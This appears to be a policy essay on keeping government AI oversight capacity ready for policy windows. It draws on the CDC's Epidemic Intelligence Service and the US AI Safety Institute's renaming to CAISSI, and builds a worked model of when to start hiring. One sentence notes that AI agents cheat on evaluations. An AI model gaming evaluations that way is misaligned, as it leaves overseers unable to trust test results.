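Alexander Langmuir was the chief epidemiologist of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 1951, during the Korean War, he started the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) as an early warning system against biological warfare (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015, *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*). The first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, according to CDC's *Timeline*. Officers serve for two years and learn mostly by investigating real outbreaks.

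Fear of a wartime attack helped to start the EIS. The attack never came, but ordinary diseases gave other people a reason to want the service. In 1955 a new polio vaccine gave some recipients polio. Langmuir's staff set up a system to track the cases and found within days that they all came from one manufacturer's vaccine. This success made the young agency's reputation. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, explains that the CDC was then an obscure body outside Washington that had to persuade Congress and the states to give it money and powers. The history attributes the CDC's success partly to fear of biological warfare and partly to the advice, laboratory services and quick local help it offered during outbreaks.

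State health departments and foreign governments can still formally ask the CDC for help with an urgent problem. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) counted 807 such investigations between 2005 and 2014, or about 81 a year. Most concerned infectious diseases, but officers also investigated drug overdoses and carbon monoxide poisoning after Hurricane Katrina. In a larger emergency, the CDC could redirect officers who were already doing similar work, as in 2014, when 46 went on Ebola investigations in West Africa and the United States.

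The EIS also helped with the kind of emergency its founder had in mind. In October 2001 somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Bales, Dannenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Responses to Anthrax Outbreaks*, identified 49 earlier CDC investigations of suspected anthrax, mostly on farms and in textile mills that processed goat hair. EIS officers had done much of this work. The experience helped the CDC decide who should take antibiotics, how to test surfaces for spores and how to decontaminate buildings. Only eight of the investigations took place after 1980, so most of the experience was more than 20 years old. Most of the researchers worked for the CDC and might be expected to think well of its record, but they also listed questions on which the old cases offered little guidance.

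About 90 per cent of officers stay in public health after their two years, and more than a third of current state epidemiologists once served in the EIS, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). In July 2025, 42 of the 95 serving officers worked in state, local and similar organisations rather than at the CDC. The programme therefore has users and former members across the country.

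These allies didn't make the programme safe. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* describes how it escaped both a plan to dismiss recent recruits across the government and a hiring freeze in early 2025. Either could have halved it. That October officers received dismissal notices, which the government then withdrew, and an official quoted by Fortune (2025) blamed a computer glitch. The classes have shrunk anyway, from about 80 officers a year a decade ago to 47 in 2025 and 40 in 2026.

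A government could copy this model for AI. A small national team might help a state investigate a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool or a wave of fraud using cloned voices, and that work would keep it in practice for a more serious incident. But the EIS had state health departments to work with from the start. Few states have an office that would know when to ask for help with an AI system, so the team might have to spend its first years finding state agencies to work with.

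### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute is the closest test of whether early AI capacity lasts. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

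President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of this work in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. But the new administration kept the institute, renaming it CAISI in June 2025 and changing its focus. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. By October 2026 the institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

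Its funding has hardly changed. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which is the same as the first budget, although the Institute for Progress puts the organisation's operating budget at $15 million. Mahmood counted 20 to 30 staff, which would be few even for the original mission.

The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Those three are at least a tenth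 of the centre's staff.

ABC News reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

The centre still publishes some work, although the same report said it had stopped publishing its research. It completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks. But the centre apparently publishes less of what safety advocates wanted, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

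Whether the institute has survived depends on what its supporters wanted. The government still has a team that tests advanced models, three years after the institute was founded and despite a change of governing party. But those who backed it in 2023 as an independent source of safety findings have got much less of what they wanted. The team probably survived partly because both administrations found it useful to test models for dangerous capabilities. Industry support probably helped too, since OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. OTA had no comparable ally in 1995, although it may be a concern when an agency's strongest supporters are the companies it tests.

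### The talent surge and the Tech Force

President Biden's October 2023 order also began an "AI talent surge", a campaign to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. By July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires. Many came through existing programmes for technologists, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and some joined a new AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security.

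Most of these people were still new when the administration changed, and federal employees have few protections against dismissal in their first year or two. In April 2025 TIME magazine reported that the new administration had pushed out many of the AI experts hired under Biden. There seems to be no official count of how many of the 200 remain, but the US Digital Service, one of the main employers of technologists in government, lost about 40 people to dismissals in February 2025. Another 21 resigned together later that month, though not all of the people who left worked on AI. CBS News reported that the CDC also lost many people it had just hired permanently after training them in its fellowships.

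Ten months after those dismissals, the same administration announced the US Tech Force, with pay of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The government evidently still wanted technical staff, but it had to start looking again. Recruitment may also be harder for years, because people considering federal jobs now know what happened to the previous group.

The Tech Force is designed to have turnover. If 500 people joined each year and each stayed for two, the government would always have the 1,000 technologists it planned for, but about half would be in their first year. Short appointments can work if other people remember how things are done. The EIS has the same turnover and has lasted since 1951, but unlike the Tech Force, it has permanent CDC staff supervising its officers, and most officers who leave stay in the field.

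The chief AI officer role that Biden's budget office required lasted better than the talent surge. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's memorandum but kept the role. Many of the officers already held another senior post, so keeping the role required little extra.

### How quickly skills go out of date

The best-known evidence on how technical skills lose value comes from *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), by the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray. They found that American graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering earn much more than other graduates at first, but that this advantage falls by more than half in the first decade after college. Job advertisements suggest that this happens because employers change the skills they ask for faster in technical occupations, so experienced workers have to keep replacing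 what they know.

A fall of half in ten years is about 7 per cent a year. This is only a rough guide to how quickly the skills of a government's AI experts would lose value, because it measures pay relative to other graduates, some of whom catch up by becoming managers. The data also predate modern chatbots.

AI systems themselves are changing much faster. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that their time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

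A particular evaluation can become outdated quickly. Suppose a government builds tests from tasks that take a person one to 16 hours, when the best models have a one-hour horizon. Sixteen hours is four doublings away, so after about 14 months the best model completes even the longest tasks half the time. If a policy window opens two years after the tests were finished, they will be too easy to distinguish a dangerous new model from an ordinary one.

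Findings about individual models go out of date even faster. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, released that model's successor 59 days later, so anyone who wanted to know about the company's latest model needed another assessment.

Deming and Noray measured people's careers and METR measured machines, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A tester whose tasks have become too easy can usually write harder ones, and some of the problems carry over. For instance, NIST has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and a tester who has learned to spot this will probably need the skill again. But if AI systems come to design and run most tests, the people hired to write tests will need to learn a rather different job.

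Legal and procedural knowledge usually lasts longer. The main law on how US federal agencies make rules dates from 1946, and an official who can write an order that survives an appeal today will mostly still be able to in ten years. Procedures for storing a company's confidential data or deciding who answers the telephone at night also change slowly. One exception came in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges often deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and agency lawyers had to rethink their arguments.

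Trust takes years to build and can last for decades, but companies often place it in individuals rather than institutions. A company may tell an engineer it has worked with for three years about a weakness in its model, but not tell the engineer's replacement. It might also stop sharing if it suspects that findings go to politicians. How long trust lasts therefore depends less on the pace of technology than on staff turnover and political independence, CAISSI's two biggest problems.

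For most teams, departures are likely to be a bigger problem than outdated skills. Skills that lose 7 per cent of their value a year take about a decade to lose half of it, while a team on staggered two-year contracts loses half its people every year. A government preparing for a policy window at an unknown date would do better to keep its people and procedures than to stockpile tests, which it can commission later if it still has the people.

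### What the survivors had in common

| Capacity | Basis | Who regularly used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Its own statute | Congressional committees | Congress stopped funding it after 23 years |
| EIS | A programme within the CDC | The CDC and state and local health departments | Running after 75 years, with smaller classes |
| US AI Safety Institute | An executive decision, within NIST | AI companies and other agencies | Still testing models, with a new mission and less independence |
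| AI talent surge | An executive order | Federal agencies | Many recruits had gone by April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers | A White House memorandum | Their own agencies | A new administration kept the role |

OTA, the only body in the table with its own statute, is also the one that closed. The statute did offer some protection, since the president could not have abolished OTA alone. But even if CAISI were put into law, its supporters would still have to defend its budget each year. Fees from developers, which Obernolte's draft includes, would reduce its dependence on Congress but make it more dependent on the industry.

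Bodies with a permanent host have lasted better. The EIS and the AI Safety Institute each belonged to a larger agency with other work and other supporters, so a politician who disliked either body had to target it specifically. Both also adapted to new demands. The EIS moved from biological warfare to disease in general, largely because health departments asked it to. The AI Safety Institute changed its work because a new administration wanted different things from it. Flexible duties allow both kinds of change, so advocates who ask for a broad mandate should expect a government they dislike to use it to redirect the work.

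The EIS also had regular users outside Washington who would quickly miss it. OTA probably lacked such users more than anything else. A new AI body could try to gain them early by taking on routine requests from states, hospitals and other agencies, but staff who are busy with small cases have less time to study the most advanced models.

Five American cases can't establish any of this. Three are only about three years old, and the EIS is famous partly because it lasted. Other programmes from the early 1950s may have had permanent hosts and loyal users and closed anyway.

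Larger studies give mixed evidence on how long government bodies last. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. The studies sampled different kinds of organisation, and Kaufman's had already survived to 1923, so young agencies may well be more likely to close. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to close when politicians hostile to them came to power. If Congress created an AI inspectorate in spring 2027 and it took 22 months to staff, it would open at about the time a new president took office in January 2029.

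## A worked calculation of when to start

A small model shows how a government might weigh the risk of missing a policy window against the cost of hiring early. Its inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often AI policy windows open or how long they last.

Suppose windows open at random, at a rate of r a year, and last D years on average. An open window is equally likely to close next month whether it opened yesterday or a year ago, so its length is exponentially distributed. Capacity takes L years to build and is useful only if it is ready before the window closes. The example uses r = 0.5 (one window every two years on average), D = 1 and L = 1.5. This lead time of 18 months falls between the earlier estimates of seven months and nearly six years for putting experts in post.

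### Starting now or when a window opens

If the government starts building when a window opens, the window has to last at least L years. The chance of that is e^(−L/D), where e is about 2.718. In the example this is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent.

If it starts now, it can be in time in two ways. One is that no window opens during the L years of building, which has a chance of e^(−rL) = e^(−0.75), or 47 per cent. The other is that a window opens after t years, before the work is finished, and lasts for the remaining L − t years. The chance of a window opening around time t is proportional to re^(−rt), and the chance that it lasts long enough is e^(−(L−t)/D). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every t between 0 and L gives:

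r[e^(−rL) − e^(−L/D)] / (1/D − r)

In the example this comes to 25 per cent. Starting now therefore gives a 72 per cent chance (47 + 25) of being ready before the first window closes, more than three times the chance if work starts late.

A good reserve might take only three months to assemble (L = 0.25). The chances are then 99 per cent if the government starts now and 78 per cent if it starts when the window opens, which is slightly better than the 72 per cent for a standing team it starts hiring today. But three months is realistic only if somebody has already vetted the experts and agreed their contracts.

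The 18-month example is close to the best case for starting early. With these values of r and D, starting now raises the chance of being ready for the first window by at most 50 percentage points, at a lead time of about 1.4 years. If building takes six years, the chance is 10 per cent for starting now and 0.2 per cent for starting late. The government will probably miss the first window either way, and the main benefit of starting now is being ready for later windows two years sooner, on average.

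The results also depend on how long windows are assumed to last. If every window lasted exactly one year, a government that needed 18 months and started late would always fail, while one that started now would succeed 78 per cent of the time.

### Depreciation and upkeep

Capacity that is ready early may lose value before anyone uses it. Suppose it loses half its value every two years, a continuous rate of 0.35 a year. Windows open at a rate of 0.5 a year, so capacity that is ready early still has on average 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59 per cent, of its value when the next window opens. This loss affects only the 47 per cent of cases in which the capacity is ready before a window opens. The expected value of starting now is therefore 0.47 × 0.59 + 0.25 = 0.53, or 53 per cent of a fully effective response.

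That rate of loss would be realistic for a team on short contracts that nobody renews. If capacity took ten years to lose half its value, which is closer to the evidence on technical skills, the figure would be 66 per cent.

Upkeep also costs money. A team that starts now is ready on average 1/r, or two years, earlier than one that waits for a window to open, so it needs two more years of upkeep. If upkeep costs u a year and a fully effective response is worth B, starting now is better when (0.53 − 0.22)B is greater than 2u. B must be more than about 6.6 years of upkeep. At the $59.2 million a year that CNAS wanted for CAISI, that is about $390 million. If the upkeep also paid for enough retraining and recruitment to prevent any loss of value, the threshold would fall to four years of upkeep, or about $240 million.

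Economists have made a similar calculation for vaccine factories. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) compares expanding production before the next serious pandemic with expanding it as fast as possible afterwards. In their model, pandemics arrive at random and the added capacity depreciates by 8 per cent a year. Building in advance would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. The world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited. Net of costs, they value building early at $735 billion and waiting at $231 billion, a gain of $504 billion.

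When Glennerster and colleagues halved the assumed probability of a pandemic, the gain fell to $293 billion, and waiting was better only if they cut the probability 20-fold. This is partly because a serious pandemic does trillions of dollars of damage, and partly because they assume that renting the factories to drug companies between pandemics would recover 70 per cent of the yearly cost. If routine work for hospitals and other agencies covered the same share of an AI team's upkeep, the threshold in the example would fall from 6.6 years of upkeep to two.

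In a later chapter in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues suggest other ways to avoid idle factories, such as paying manufacturers a retainer to keep the option of adding production lines. Germany signed contracts with five manufacturers in 2022 to keep production ready. Regular use also helps show whether capacity works. During COVID-19, contamination stopped the American company Emergent BioSolutions from fulfilling its reserve contracts.

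Pandemic planners have much better data than exists for AI policy windows, including records of 476 epidemics since 1600, but they still disagree about how often pandemics occur. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in a working paper with the same title, expected a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 once in 138 years and estimated the gain from building vaccine factories early at over $400 billion. The 2023 version changed the frequency to once in 105 years, and another forecast cited in the later chapter is for at least one every 50 years. The case for building early holds across this range because the benefits are so large. An AI team's benefits might be as large, but nobody has a comparable estimate of them.

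### When waiting wins

If policy windows open at random, planning to start in a year or two as a compromise can't be the best choice. If no window opens during the delay, the government faces the same odds as before, and if one does open, it has to start late. A planned delay is therefore a gamble between starting now and starting late, so its value lies between the values of those two options.

Waiting is still better, even if upkeep is free, when windows open less than about once every 12 or 13 years and idle capacity loses half its value every two years. At one window a decade, starting now is worth 26 per cent of a full response and waiting is worth 22 per cent, so a full response would have to be worth nearly 250 years of upkeep to justify starting now.

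The government may also learn during the delay which experts it needs. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a general rule for such choices, which is that waiting is better while the reward grows faster than delay reduces its value, and the time to act is when the two rates are equal. In the example, windows open at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and each one that opens during the delay reduces the expected value from 53 to 22 per cent, a loss of 58 per cent. Delay therefore reduces the expected value by 0.5 × 0.58, or about 29 per cent a year, before counting upkeep. Waiting is better only while learning increases the value of future capacity at a faster rate than that.

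In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord thought that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done then instead of later, when it would be better aimed and have better tools. Ord called this problem "nearsightedness" and expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. A tenfold gain spread evenly over that period is only about 7 to 10 per cent a year, too little to justify waiting in the example. To justify waiting, the gain would have to come within about eight years. It might, since people probably learn most about a technology shortly before it arrives.

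Ord still thought that work to set a better direction, improve an organisation or attract more people could be ten times as valuable early on. Some tasks also have to be done in sequence, so hiring more people cannot always shorten L, although Ord was least certain how many years' head start this required. Ord therefore favoured general preparation for the following decade, which ended in 2024, and more research on specific risks after that. This is another reason for a government to hire people with general skills first.

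Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that one reason to prepare for early dangers, even unlikely ones, is that fewer people will have worked on them by the time they arrive. The paper compares safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with work for human-level AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. One model multiplies three ratios: the relative likelihood of early arrival (0.22), how much better aimed today's work would be at the early problem (1.5), and how much more work the later problem would eventually receive (10). The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

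A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. It gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. The inputs are medians of five to eight estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The estimates varied so much that the first model would give 0.12 with the lowest and 153 with the highest. The point about neglect is more reliable than the numbers. An extra AI team would probably matter more in a policy window next year than in one in 2035, when governments may have many more experts. The timing model leaves this out because it gives all windows equal value.

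Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, studied the related question of how fast funders should spend money on making artificial general intelligence safe. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5 per cent of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent, at a time when funders were spending at most 3 per cent. But in most cases the best schedule was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the interest.

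Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait depends on lead time. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that has to build plants before it knows future demand. More uncertainty makes the company wait when a plant takes one year to build, but can make it start slightly earlier and build smaller when a plant takes eight years. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* similarly finds that uncertainty discourages investment when lags are short, but that some uncertainty can encourage it when lags are long.

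When to start also depends on the size of the commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, finds that uncertainty raises the value of postponing an irreversible commitment but can also raise the value of a small pilot. This fits Collingridge's preference for easily reversed decisions, such as hiring a few analysts first.

### Where the four views disagree

The table shows the results of changing one input at a time to reflect each view. The figures are shares of a fully effective response, before subtracting upkeep, if idle capacity loses half its value every two years.

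| View | Input | Start when a window opens | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build standing capacity first | As in the example | 22% | 53% |
| Prepare crisis plans and reserves | Building takes three months | 78% | 62% |
| Pass the law first | Late capacity is worth 70% as much | 77% | 72% |
| Wait | Windows last three years on average | 61% | 68% |

Supporters of standing capacity rely on long lead times and short windows, and supporters of reserves dispute the lead time. If the government can assemble experts in three months, it does better to call them when a window opens than to keep a team whose skills decay while it waits. But it could also refresh an existing team in those three months, so 62 per cent is probably too low.

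People who want to pass the law first dispute the assumption that late capacity is worthless, because the law stays in force while the agency hires. In the example, starting late is the better choice if late staff are worth more than about 61 per cent as much as staff who are ready on time. They also think a policy window is open now, so they focus on the law's lead time. In the invented inspectorate, a law took seven months with a ready draft and 17 without one. If windows last a year on average, the chances of passing it before the window closes are 56 and 24 per cent respectively.

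People who would wait expect governments to have longer to respond. Even with three-year windows, starting now is slightly better than waiting before upkeep is counted, but the response has to be worth about 27 years of upkeep to justify starting now. They may also think that learning is worth more than 29 per cent a year, or that B is negative because a prepared agency would write bad rules sooner, in which case no starting date makes the agency worthwhile.

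### Windows with known dates

Some windows follow the political calendar, as Howlett's Canadian evidence suggests. When the opening date is known, it can be best for the government to wait and start L years before it. The next US presidential term begins in January 2029, so work on a team that takes 18 months to build should start in July 2027. For the Congress that meets in January 2027, work should have started in July 2025. If it starts in December 2026 and the window lasts a year on average, the team has about a 24 per cent chance of being ready before the window closes.

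Lead times are uncertain, so it helps to allow some slack. Suppose a team is equally likely to need 18 or 24 months. Starting 18 months ahead gives an expected value of 80 per cent, because a team that is six months late has a 61 per cent chance of finishing before the window closes. Starting 24 months ahead gives 92 per cent, even though a team that finishes early loses 16 per cent of its value while it waits.

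To use a known date, a government also has to plan far enough ahead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If ministers planned hiring only two years ahead, they would start a six-year project four years late.
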